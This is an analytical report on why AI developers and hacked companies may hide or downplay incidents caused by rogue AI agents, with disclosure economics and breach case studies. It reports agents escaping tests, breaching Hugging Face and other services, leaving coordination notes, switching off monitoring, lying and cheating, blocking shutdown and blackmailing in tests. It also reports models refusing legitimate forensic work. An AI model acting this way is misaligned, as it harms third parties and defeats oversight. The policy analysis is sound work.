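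OpenAI accepted that cost, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. The case is weaker evidence of candour, because the company confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it the same day. The loss was also easier to bear because OpenAI had other new models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Developers decide for themselves how much deception in a test is acceptable, and a company whose only new model was already late would have had a stronger reason to accept the same scores.

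Developers also have reason to word their disclosures carefully because business customers give agents access to their own files and systems. There is no public evidence that customers left OpenAI over the summer's incidents, but what the company chose to emphasize suggests that it had them in mind. In its technical report, OpenAI stresses that the attack did not affect customer data or the working of its products, that an internal-only model was mainly responsible, and that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. All of this may be true and useful to know, but it also helps OpenAI reassure customers.

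Concern about investors may be an even stronger motive. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) dates OpenAI's reported filing for a stock market listing to June, so agents were escaping from OpenAI's tests while the company was preparing to go public. New York served the subpoena in the title on June 12 for a coalition of 42 states, before the Hugging Face attack. A company about to list its shares has an obvious interest in avoiding bad news. Nobody has shown that the listing influenced any decision about disclosure. Misleading investors is also legally risky, so a planned listing may give a company a reason to disclose an incident as well as a reason to play it down.

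All these consequences hurt a company more when it has competitors. If every developer stopped its hacking tests after an escape, none would fall behind. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August, demanding that it stop the tests behind the breach until it could show they were safe. They made this demand only of OpenAI, so a rival with the same weakness and no public incident could keep testing.

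### The penalty for speaking first

The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because any developer that had a similar escape and kept it quiet has faced no subpoena about it. A company that expects to be subpoenaed after disclosing an incident has a reason to wait for another company to disclose first.

OpenAI's experience is a poor test of whether developers are penalized for disclosure, however. Its agents did more damage than Anthropic's, the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI was already facing state inquiries and lawsuits over ChatGPT. Anthropic disclosed its incidents voluntarily, and neither the fifteen-state letter nor the California suit targets Anthropic. The states may be punishing OpenAI for the size of the incident or the way the facts emerged, rather than for disclosing it.

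Developers also have reason to fear how officials will retell an incident. Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model", which sounds like a product launch, but the main model was a research prototype that escaped from a test. The Alabama Attorney General called the affair an "AI lab leak" that had confirmed Americans' worst fears about AI. A cautious press officer who reads such statements will want to give politicians as little vivid detail as possible. The text of OpenAI's July 21 post is frank, but its title, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, does not reveal that OpenAI's own models were the attackers.

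New regulation is the larger political risk. Three days after that post, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was calling for more insight into how all AI companies use their own models internally. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes her and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works for a competitor and made a similar demand. Developers have had the most freedom in their internal use of models, so an incident that draws attention to it could hurt the whole industry. There is little direct evidence that fear of regulation has led any developer to hold back. OpenAI publicly favours safety standards for the industry, and a company that expects regulation anyway may prefer to help write it.

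### Research finding or security incident?

An organisation can play an incident down without anyone in it wanting to mislead. If an agent gets around a restriction, this can be classed as either a security incident or a research finding, and much depends on which the first person to see the evidence chooses. A security incident normally has someone on call, a severity rating, a deadline and a list of people to inform, often including lawyers. A research finding has an author, who may write it up over several months and publish it with results from other models.

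Staff who see a behaviour every day have little reason to report one more case to the security team. OpenAI describes an incident that began on May 12, when an agent in training could not reach a protein database file it needed. The agent left a note in the company's software store, for other agents that might have the file, that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the message board grew from there. To a researcher, the note would look like a curious case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade, finds it in all current leading models, and says that a clever shortcut is sometimes what the designers want.

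A developer can also overlook misalignment by treating an incident as a security problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies. A security team fixes the vulnerability the agents used to get out, as OpenAI's responders did in July, but it may not ask why they left, and the researchers who could answer that question may never see the ticket.

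Some behaviour falls between the two categories, and neither team owns it. In September, OpenAI coined the term "agent spam" for models posting on other people's websites, behaviour it said falls outside traditional security categories. By then it had told dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected them. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) also reports that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services and that the company was removing users' images from hosting sites. OpenAI found a great many such cases once it had named them and started a review to find them. This supports its claim that it had previously misfiled them, but labelling them as research would have suited a company that wanted to keep them quiet just as well.

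Frequent false alarms make the quieter category more attractive. OpenAI has not published how many of its security alerts turn out to be harmless, but a test of hacking skill is bound to set off many harmless ones. Suppose a team receives 200 alerts a month from such tests and one of them matters. An engineer who lets every run continue will be right 99.5% of the time. Colleagues will notice each run the engineer stops needlessly, but it may take weeks for anyone to discover the one that should have been stopped.

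A warning can also stall because nobody is responsible for passing it on. News of the message board seen in late May had not reached the leaders who handled the July takeover. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response and is separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents that arise in training. Both measures imply that warnings had no clear path before. Of the motives and pressures within a developer, this lack of clear responsibility is the least sinister and has the best evidence, because OpenAI has admitted the failure.

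Outside investigations can also discourage employees from raising concerns. The Alabama Attorney General demanded the name of every OpenAI employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The names would help the state learn what the company knew, but an engineer who sends a worried message may now end up on a list that the company's lawyers compile for a state prosecutor. Fifteen states had asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct, but even an employee who is protected from retaliation may not want to become a witness.

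### Developers that published anyway

Developers publish a good deal about models that misbehave, which suggests that these pressures are not overwhelming. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Gordon Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls developers "remarkably transparent". He cites Anthropic's report in May 2025 that its newest model had tried to blackmail its creator in a test, and the company's 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out covert sabotage. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown, but that is a weaker example of self-reporting because Palisade Research, an outside group, ran the test.

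This kind of candour can benefit a developer. In early 2026, Goldstein saw no federal standards for reporting AI safety problems and expected none for years. He proposed that the leading developers form a coalition to set common reporting requirements, partly because they had been "responsibly transparent". Letting developers set their own requirements would be very favourable to them. OpenAI has also used its openness, citing its published reports in response to California's lawsuit.

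Incidents are also hard to keep secret. Employees or others close to OpenAI told reporters about the agent's notes in July and the wiki in September, and the news about Astra reached the press before the company announced it. A company that is found out can then be accused of hiding the incident as well as causing it. When the wiki story broke, the headline of Collins (2026), *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, gave the concealment as much weight as the hijacking. Florida's suit over ChatGPT treats concealment as a wrong in itself. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings". Disclosure can bring bad press too. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Sabin (2026), *OpenAI had warnings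 before its agents broke out*, led with the warnings the company had missed. Still, a company that waits to disclose may face a second bad story about the concealment.

This argument for honesty works only if outsiders are likely to discover the incident. They probably will if it appears in a wiki's public edit history or if the victim has its own security team. An escape that stays inside the developer's network, like the one in Case A, will probably go undiscovered unless an employee talks.

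So what developers publish has to be compared with what they could safely have kept to themselves. Most of Goldstein's examples come from staged tests, in which nobody outside the company was harmed, the developer chose when to publish, and the finding could make the model look capable. These examples show that developers will admit what their models might do, but they are weak evidence that a developer would admit that a model had already done it while staff watched and let the run continue.

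Two disclosures were made despite stronger reasons to stay quiet. Anthropic announced real intrusions that two of the three victims had not noticed, although an outside partner's error was partly to blame. OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could switch off monitoring, when California was already investigating the company and could be expected to use the admission. If legal fear had controlled what OpenAI published, it would not have released that report. The remaining omissions may also have an innocent explanation. Investigations take time, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave that reason in July when he declined to answer reporters' questions.

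Time does not explain every gap so well. OpenAI has described what its agents did in great technical detail but has said much less about which employees knew and what they decided. It has published summaries of other incidents without naming the organisations affected, which protects them but makes the summaries hard to check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave Congress a count of incidents in August. The closest figure to a total for OpenAI, more than 80, became public in November because California included it in a lawsuit. This pattern fits selective disclosure better than an absence of motives to hide. The pressures on a developer seem too weak to keep a dramatic incident quiet once others know part of it, but strong enough to affect when the company speaks and whether it admits how often such incidents happen.

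## Why would a hacked company play an incident down?

A company that a rogue model breaks into may prefer to say little about it, even though it did not build the model and so should have less to hide than the developer. Its motives are easier to study than the developer's, because companies have been disclosing, minimising and hiding ordinary break-ins for more than twenty years.

### What disclosure costs

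Investors punish a company that announces a hack, though usually not for long. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun) found that a company's stock returns drop and selling increases when it first discloses a hack, but only briefly. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) reviews studies whose findings range from no significant effect to a loss of 2.1% within two days. One of those studies found a fall of 0.6% on the day of disclosure, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion.

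The people who decide when to disclose may also have money at stake. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were inclined to trade on news of attacks their companies were keeping secret. They did so less where state law clearly required a report.

Losing customers can hurt a company for longer than a dip in its share price. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, penalised four technology companies over how they had described break-ins. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out that the SEC expected disclosure to affect the companies' ability to attract and keep customers. In Case B, the booking company's customers are clinics, and they would ask at once whether the intruder had seen patient records. On the third day nobody knows yet, and the company would be reluctant to tell them that. Disclosure also invites lawsuits, and regulators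 may ask about the weakness that let the intruder in.

Finding out who the intruder was costs more money, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* that the usual measures of a breach count the company's own losses, such as legal fees and a lower share price, but leave out fraud against the people whose records the intruder took. A company deciding whether to investigate may likewise leave out the benefit to others. Suppose the booking company has spent its $300,000 on the clean-up and could spend another $200,000 on tracing the attack to its source. The answer might save dozens of other firms from the same agents, but the booking company has already changed its passwords and would gain little. If it considers only its own costs and benefits, it won't pay for the trace.

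### Yahoo, Uber and four SolarWinds customers

In December 2014, Yahoo's security team learned within days of an intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels". According to the SEC (2018), these included usernames, email addresses and phone numbers from hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo did not mention the theft in its public filings for nearly two years, according to a summary in NYU's database of securities cases. *Yahoo's Remnants Will Pay $35 Million to SEC Over Massive Data Breach* (Vanian, 2018) reports the SEC's allegation that senior managers did not fully investigate what the security team had already found. The $35 million penalty was about seven cents for each of the 500 million users affected.

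Uber went further in 2016, after hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers. It paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's data security at the time. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, of obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony, which means hiding a serious crime that one knows about. A judge sentenced him in 2023 to three years' probation, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, a report reposted by the blogger Dissent (2025). The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to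 the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

The four companies in the October 2024 cases acted more as a cautious company would. All had used SolarWinds' Orion software, into which Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code. The SEC's announcement, reprinted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024), describes what each company wrote and what it already knew.

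| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC found it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Break-ins were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of its data |
| Avaya | $1 million | The intruder had read a "limited number" of its email messages | The intruder had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Intrusions and their risks, in generic terms | The SolarWinds intruder had entered its systems |
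| Mimecast | $990,000 | An attack had taken place | What kind of code the intruder took, and how many encrypted credentials it accessed |

Unisys and Avaya come closest to downplaying, because they had information that contradicted the impression they gave. The SEC alleged negligence, not deliberate fraud, in all four cases. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the settlements and accused their colleagues of judging the companies' wording in hindsight. Their objection is strongest for Check Point. Davis Polk's *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures* explains that a federal judge had already rejected a similar claim against SolarWinds itself.

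Avaya's case is the most relevant to a rogue model, because the SEC also faulted the company for leaving out that the intruder was probably working for a government. Davis Polk, another law firm, objects that the SEC's disclosure rules don't require a company to identify its attacker. If the SEC is right, a listed company that has good evidence of an AI intruder may sometimes have to share it with investors. But that gives the company no reason to look for such evidence, because it can't leave out evidence it doesn't have.

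The SEC could find these companies because it knew what they had in common. After the SolarWinds attack became public, it wrote to hundreds of listed companies and asked how the attack had affected them. A regulator looking for a rogue model's victims could do the same, but to know whom to ask, it would need the developer to hand over its record of the agents' outgoing connections.

### Counting what companies hide

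Researchers have tried several indirect ways to estimate how often companies hide break-ins, because the total can't be worked out from proven cases. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with those that companies knew about but kept quiet until an outsider discovered them. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), covers US-listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider revealed a hidden one. The fall was 4.83% when the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks.

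The obvious reading is that companies announce small attacks and hide big ones, though investors might instead be punishing the cover-up. To check, the three researchers also rated attacks by the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach, and the hidden attacks were worse by this measure too. A harder problem is that the study includes only hidden attacks that somebody found. Outsiders are probably more likely to discover a large theft than a small one, so the attacks that stayed hidden for good may be milder than those in the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that companies hide some serious attacks, but weaker evidence that the typical hidden attack is serious.

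The risk of lawsuits seems to push companies both to hide attacks and to disclose them. Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that when a company calls an attack too minor to report, its real reason is fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure. Yet the companies that disclosed were more often in high-tech industries, where the researchers consider the risk of lawsuits highest. Their explanation is that hiding an attack adds to a company's liability. The companies that kept quiet had fewer stock analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. The researchers estimate that managers disclose once investors think there is a 40% chance that an attack has happened. Few investors would think a rogue model that likely at a company that sells appointment software.

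Bisogni and colleagues used differences between state laws to study which breaches become public. They divide breaches into four groups: those the company never detects, those it detects but tells nobody about, those it reports only to the people affected, and those that become public. They studied about 1,500 publicly known breaches from 2014 and 2015. They assumed that companies in the same industry suffer breaches at the same rate in every state, so differences in the number of known breaches should come largely from the law. States whose attorney general published companies' notification letters had 43% more known breaches, and states that made companies notify credit agencies had 34% more. States that let a company stay silent if it judged harm to customers unlikely had 21% fewer. Larger potential penalties made no significant difference.

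The model predicted 1,264 public breaches for 2015 if every state had adopted the most revealing rules. The actual number was 781, so at least 483 did not become public. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from states that lacked the rules on publishing letters and telling credit agencies, which mainly make public the breaches that companies have already reported to their customers. The rest comes from the exemption for breaches unlikely to cause harm, which companies could legally keep quiet. The model can't count breaches that companies failed to detect or illegally hid in every state. It also assigns each breach to the state where the company is headquartered, although the duty to notify depends on where the customers live.

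Ransomware offers a better chance of counting the missing cases, because the criminals keep records too. *Capture-recapture* is a method that biologists developed for counting animals. If one list has *a* attacks, another has *b*, and *m* attacks appear on both, the total *N* is roughly

N ≈ (a × b) / m

provided that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied a more elaborate version to Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They linked police reports, the client records of an incident-response firm, and the websites where ransomware gangs post data from victims who refuse to pay. For companies with more than 250 employees, the police list had 48 attacks, the gangs' websites had 19, and 10 appeared on both. The simple formula gives about 91 attacks in total. But a victim whose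 data is already on a gang's website has less reason to avoid the police, so the two lists probably overlap too much and the formula gives too low a figure. With all three lists and a model that allows for such links, Meurs and colleagues estimated 138.

They estimate that the police knew about 41.4% of these attacks. That figure appears to count attacks found on any of the three lists. But their table shows that the police knew about 48 of 138, or about 35%. Either way, most large Dutch companies hit by ransomware seem not to have told the police, even though ransomware is hard to overlook.

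No gang would publish a list of a rogue model's victims, but the developer's logs could serve the same purpose. Anthropic's July disclosure allows a very small comparison of this kind, since two of the three organisations in its logs had not noticed Claude's intrusion. Three cases are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that a good part of unreported AI intrusions may be ones the victim never noticed, rather than ones it chose to hide.

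In a 2026 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 55.2% of the security and IT staff whose employer had suffered a recent breach said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when it should have been reported. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026), published on Bitdefender's own site, presents this as a rise from 42% in 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Bitdefender surveyed 1,200 people in six countries between April and June.

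The rise may not be real. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) reports the earlier 42% as a share of everyone surveyed. The 2026 figure covers only people who had experienced a breach, roughly half of the sample, and falls to about 28% when everyone is included. The 2023 survey also had only about 400 respondents, all at companies with 1,000 or more employees. Respondents decided for themselves which breaches should have been reported, and Bitdefender sells protection against breaches. Unlike the other methods, the survey still covers instructions that never show up in a share price or a police file. In 2023, 30% of respondents said they had actually kept a breach quiet.

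### Why there is often no written report

A hacked company's lawyers often make sure that nobody writes the findings down, so even a determined investigator may find few records. US courts generally can't force a company to hand over confidential exchanges with its lawyers or material prepared for a lawsuit. If an outside lawyer hires the technical investigators, their work may get the same protection. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

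For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to produce one. Two court cases, involving the bank Capital One and the store chain Rutter's, had made lawyers less confident that they could keep a report confidential. One lawyer said that when the other side demands the report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" One investigator estimated that under 5% of cases had a formal report.

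The reports that exist give too favourable a picture. Several lawyers said they were more willing to order a report when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. They also edit what investigators write, and one asks for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Many keep written material from insurers, regulators and the police because they fear that sharing it would end its legal protection.

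Insurers helped create this arrangement, although it limits the information they receive too. The emergency number on a cyber insurance policy often connects the customer straight to a law firm. Some of these firms get most of their work this way and handle thousands of incidents a year using the same routine. Investigators depend on the firms for business, and some told Schwarcz and colleagues that they avoid suggesting tests the lawyers haven't asked for. The question of whether an AI acted on its own falls outside the routine and would cost extra to investigate, so it could easily go unasked.

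The lawyers are right that early theories are often wrong. One described a chief executive who concluded that hackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that machine. Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, and the researchers did not speak to companies' in-house lawyers. Still, an early sign of a rogue model would look to a lawyer much like the theories they strike out, because it would be unproven, dramatic, and likely to interest a journalist.

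### If the intruder may be an AI

A victim can usually repair the damage without learning who did it. The booking company in Case B needs to find how the intruder got in, close that route, replace the stolen passwords and check what the intruder read. These steps are the same whether the intruder was a teenager, a criminal gang or an escaped agent. The intruder's identity matters to the developer, which could stop the agents, and to the other companies they might enter next.

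Blaming criminals is also easier. Customers have heard that explanation before and rarely ask for proof. A company that blames an AI will have to explain how it knows, and it may have to accuse a developer whose models it uses. In most cases criminals will be responsible, so a company that blames them without checking is more likely to be careless than dishonest.

Insurance could further discourage a hacked company from identifying the intruder. If its policy covered criminal hacking but excluded losses caused by AI, the company might lose its claim by finding that the intruder was an escaped agent. Its lawyers would then have a financial reason to close the inquiry before the intruder was identified. The strength of this motive depends on each policy's wording, and a company whose policy treats all intruders alike would not have it.

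A company with poor security may also have a motive to blame an AI, because it can then present itself as the victim of an attack no one could have stopped. Bisogni and colleagues note that a company disclosing a breach can describe breaches as common in its industry and not necessarily a result of its own practices. An advanced AI would be an even better excuse. Some companies may therefore claim an AI attack with little evidence, and an office that collects such claims would have to ask for logs before believing them.

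The chance of compensation is perhaps a victim's best reason to find out whether an escaped agent was responsible. A criminal gang will never pay the booking company's $300,000, but a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue could, and it would probably rather settle than have its agents discussed in court. However, a settlement might require the victim to keep quiet. The company also has this motive only if it already suspects an escaped agent, and in Case B it has no particular reason to.

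### Hugging Face and the other services

Unlike Yahoo, Hugging Face disclosed its breach within days, before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company admitted that the intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code through a weakness in the company's data processing. Hugging Face then published a 23-page technical report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the report with the short update OpenAI published at about the same time.

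Many of the usual motives for playing down an incident were weak for Hugging Face. It has no publicly traded shares, and it found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Its users are largely AI developers, who would find an attack by an AI agent interesting as well as worrying, and a detailed account of the attack makes the company look competent. An appointment-booking company would get less credit for being equally open.

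The investigation would also have been too hard for most companies. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work because it involved attack code. Hugging Face switched to a freely downloadable model that it could run itself. A victim unable to do that might have given up after the first refusal and truthfully reported an unidentified intruder.

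A hacked company with business ties to the AI's developer has some reason to describe the developer's part gently. Hugging Face was candid about the attack, and after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. This may well be right, but the two companies do business with each other, and OpenAI had just given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work.

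The other services that OpenAI's agents reached in July attracted much less attention. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents accessed four accounts, using one to relay traffic and prepare attacks and another to store data, and only reading from the other two. OpenAI was the first to tell the public about these accounts, and it did not name the services. The services' earlier silence is weak evidence of concealment, because the agents used exposed credentials and would have looked like customers signing in.

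Modal Labs, which rents out computing power for AI, spoke publicly after Reuters reported that the agents had used its platform. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own systems were not compromised. Hugging Face amended its report the next day to say the same. This distinction is accurate, and it also best protects Modal's reputation. Hugging Face had called the customer's open service the "attack launchpad", but neither Modal nor OpenAI publicly identified the customer.

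## When does silence pay, and what can a reporting duty change?

Developers and hacked companies have reasons to say little about a rogue model, yet some speak up. Economists have studied similar disclosure decisions since the early 1980s, mostly those of companies deciding whether to give investors bad news. Economic theories help explain when a company benefits from staying silent, and how much a legal duty would have to change its incentives before it no longer did.

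### Why silence can give a company away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a company may be unable to hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone knows that each company has learned its own value and can prove it at no cost. If only companies worth more than 90 announced their value, investors would price every silent company at the average of the rest, which is 45. Any silent company worth more than 45 would then gain by speaking. Once those companies had spoken, the silent ones would be worth 22.5 on average, and those worth more than that would speak too. This continues until only a company worth 0 has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades,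 and proves that full disclosure is the only stable outcome.

The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the company has news. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced their break-ins in July 2026, the public did not know whether other developers had news too. A developer that said nothing might have searched its logs and found an intrusion, searched and found none, or never searched.

### When outsiders can't tell whether there is news

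That doubt is enough to stop the unravelling, as Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed. Suppose now that the company learns its value only with probability q, and otherwise knows nothing and can't prove its ignorance. Companies that know their value stay silent if it is below some threshold t. Investors who hear nothing have to average over two possibilities. The company may be ignorant, in which case it is worth 50 on average, or it may be hiding a value below t, in which case it is worth t/2 on average. A company worth exactly t does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so t must equal the price of a silent company:

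t = [(1 − q)·50 + q·(t/100)·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·t/100]

This simplifies to t = 100·√(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), which gives the following results.

| Chance that a company knows its value (q) | Threshold for silence (t) | Companies that don't know | Companies that know and hide it | All silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| 90% | 24 | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

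A law that requires companies to monitor their systems raises q. If outsiders know about the monitoring, they are less likely to believe that a silent company is ignorant, so companies with moderately bad news start to disclose it. As q rises from 50% to 90%, the value below which companies stay silent falls from 41 to 24.

But the share of companies hiding something barely changes over that range. Each company that knows its value is less likely to hide it, but more companies know their value. Companies also disclose the worst news last. A company worth 10 keeps quiet until q reaches almost 99%. Evidence that a model may have escaped would be among the worst news a developer could have.

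Even with perfect monitoring, some companies would stay silent if disclosure were expensive. Smith's notes also cover a version of the argument, from the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, in which disclosure has a fixed cost c. A company then discloses only if its value is at least c above the price investors put on a silent company. If every company knows its value, the threshold t in this example satisfies t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 10, every company worth less than 20 would stay silent, although investors would know that each of them had bad news. Dye was writing about information that moves the share price without affecting future earnings, whereas disclosing an escaped agent can bring lawsuits or stop a product's release.

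Real managers reveal bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites research finding this for earnings forecasts, and suggests that managers may fear lawsuits over late disclosure or want a reputation for candour. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, which fits a company about to list its shares much better than one with no plans to do so.

### What a penalty has to add

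A legal duty can make silence more expensive. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits, lost sales and delayed releases, and that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an incident it keeps quiet. These figures are illustrative, like the others in this calculation. A company that considers only its expected costs will report if

50 ≤ 0.3 × (F + L)

where F is the fine and L is everything else that being caught would cost, both in millions of dollars. F and L together must reach about $167 million. With a fine of $1 million, the law deters silence only if being caught costs about $166 million more. Roughly $50 million of that is what an honest report would have cost anyway, so the remaining $116 million has to come from the cover-up itself, perhaps through larger damages or customers who no longer trust the company.

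A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. The expected fine would then be $180 million, which is enough on its own to deter silence. The developer in Cases A, B and C has only $2 billion in revenue, so the same percentage gives an expected fine of $18 million. It would still gain by keeping quiet unless its cost of reporting were also much lower.

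The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. If that chance falls below about 8%, even the $600 million fine is not enough by itself to deter silence. In Case A, where outsiders have no evidence, the chance could easily be lower.

### Audits and honest ignorance

An authority can raise the chance of discovery by inspecting companies. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) model how often it would need to do so. Their model has two connected companies, each of which chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the break-ins it detects. The authority uses each report to help protect the other company. It also audits companies at random and fines any found to have had an unreported break-in.

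A company that reports bears the disclosure cost D. If it stays silent, it pays only when audited, which happens with probability a, but then it bears both D and the fine S. It will therefore report if

a ≥ D / (D + S)

Without audits, a fine of any size is useless in this model, because no company has to pay it. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the authority must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme give the example of Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012 and would have needed over 40,000 audits.

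Raising the fine would let the authority do fewer audits, but it would also hurt companies that did nothing dishonest, because an audit can show that a break-in happened without showing whether the company knew. In Laube and Böhme's model, a company that missed a break-in pays the same fine as one that hid it. They assume that companies miss a fifth of break-ins, which they consider optimistic. Heavy fines and frequent audits can also push companies to spend more on security than it is worth to society. Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting doesn't always leave society better off, even if the authority makes good use of the reports.

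The German figure is less discouraging when applied to AI developers, because only a small number of companies train the most capable models and an authority could audit all of them every year. It might also be better able to tell concealment from ignorance, because a developer's records can show who opened an alert and what they wrote about it. An auditor would need the original alerts and messages, since a company's lawyers may have made sure that no final report exists. A rogue model has too many possible victims for an authority to audit more than a small fraction of them.

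### The incentive not to look

Lawmakers can avoid fining honest companies by starting both the duty to report and the time allowed for it only when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. This is fairer, but it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out.

Suppose a developer sees an alert that has an even chance of being a real escape. Investigating would settle the question and cost $2 million. If the escape is real, the developer will have to report it, at the same $50 million cost as before, so the expected cost of investigating is 2 + 0.5 × 50 = $27 million. If the developer closes the ticket without investigating, outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering a real escape. The developer would then bear the $50 million cost but pay no fine, because it didn't know. The expected cost of not investigating is 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = $7.5 million, so the developer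 saves an expected $19.5 million by staying ignorant.

A larger fine for concealment would change neither figure, because the developer conceals nothing in either case. With these numbers, lawmakers would need to set a fine of at least $130 million for failing to discover an incident that the developer should have found. They could also require developers to keep logs and investigate certain alerts, and check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong.

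This example leaves out the benefits of looking. A company with an intruder in its systems usually wants to know, because the intruder could do more damage. In a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found that a reporting duty can lead companies to spend too much on detecting break-ins and too little on preventing them, although some kinds of enforcement may shift spending away from detection. So a reporting duty need not make companies less watchful. The temptation not to look is probably greatest when an escape would do the developer little harm, as in Case A. No study seems to have examined whether AI developers respond this way.

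Evidence suggests that companies misstate when they learned of a break-in. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) examined 250 serious incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021, looking mainly at whether insiders sold shares before the date the company claimed to have discovered the incident. Sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before that date and then returned to normal. About 24% of the incidents had these extra sales, worth around $1 million on average, and similar companies that had not been hacked showed no comparable rise. By selling early, the insiders avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days.

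Suspicious discovery dates were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a deadline, and less common when the company had strong internal controls or a high risk of being sued. Companies with suspicious dates also tended to file their reports near the end of the permitted period. Lin and She call their evidence suggestive because they could not observe the true discovery dates. Some companies may have honestly dated discovery from the day they confirmed the break-in, while managers who had heard the first suspicions were already selling shares. Even so, an early sign is only a suspicion, and if the reporting period starts at confirmation, a company can withhold that sign for as long as confirmation takes.

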